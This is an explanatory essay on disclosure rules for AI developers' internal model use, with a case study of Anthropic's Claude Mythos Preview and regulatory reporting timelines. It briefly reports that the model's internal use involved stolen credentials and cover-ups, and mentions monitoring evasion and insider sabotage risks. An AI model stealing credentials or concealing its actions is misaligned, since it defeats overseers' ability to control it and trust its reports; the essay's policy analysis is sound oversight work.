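There are reasons to keep some answers private. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel pressure to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help people, or models, evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They propose new capability test scores after each major internal model update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

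This would improve on current practice, but the list omits the date on which staff first got access to a model, which is one of the simplest and most useful facts to disclose. The date would reveal little about how the model works, and outsiders need it to measure how long the developer had the model to itself.

Delaney and colleagues focus on when a company should report to regulators. Their standard covers any internal system that is riskier than everything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained with a method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If such a system undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months.

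Each report would have to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Information about insider threats would go in a separate confidential annex, since a description of the company's defences could help a malicious employee. The standard would still depend on the company's honesty, but an official could challenge a full argument more easily than a short summary.

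### What a reader could have known about Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a risk report on February 24, 2026, the day its staff got the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has the same date.

Someone who read both documents that day could have learned much about the general dangers. The policy's sabotage threshold concerned the kind of harm a misaligned model might do inside the company, and the risk report listed sabotage by AI as a possible threat. Anthropic also admitted in the report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders. All of this was relevant to a powerful new model with access to the company's code.

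The reader could not have learned how Mythos Preview would behave in staff use, because wide use was only beginning. Anthropic published its official account of the model's internal use in the system card on April 7, 42 days after that use began. In it, Anthropic described the stolen credentials, the cover-ups and the failings of its 24-hour check, and gave the date when staff first had access.

California's law may not have required an earlier report. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Outside pilot users had early versions before April 7. Their access did not trigger the duty if they were mainly evaluating the model, but a public report may have been due sooner if they were using it for their own work.

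State officials might have heard about the model earlier through a scheduled summary, which would have been secret, but only if one happened to fall due in time. Suppose a company reports every 91 days and a model spends 42 days in internal use between first staff access and its first outside customers. If that period starts at random, the chance that a summary falls due within it is 42 ÷ 91, or about 46%.

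METR was also assessing Anthropic's most capable internal models for part of this period, until March 16. But it published its report six weeks after the announcement and avoided singling out companies.

The standard that Delaney and colleagues later proposed would have required Anthropic to send regulators a new safety argument by about March 10, assuming that the model's arrival had undermined the old one. That would have been 28 days before the announcement, early enough for officials to ask how closely Anthropic was monitoring the model as it worked.
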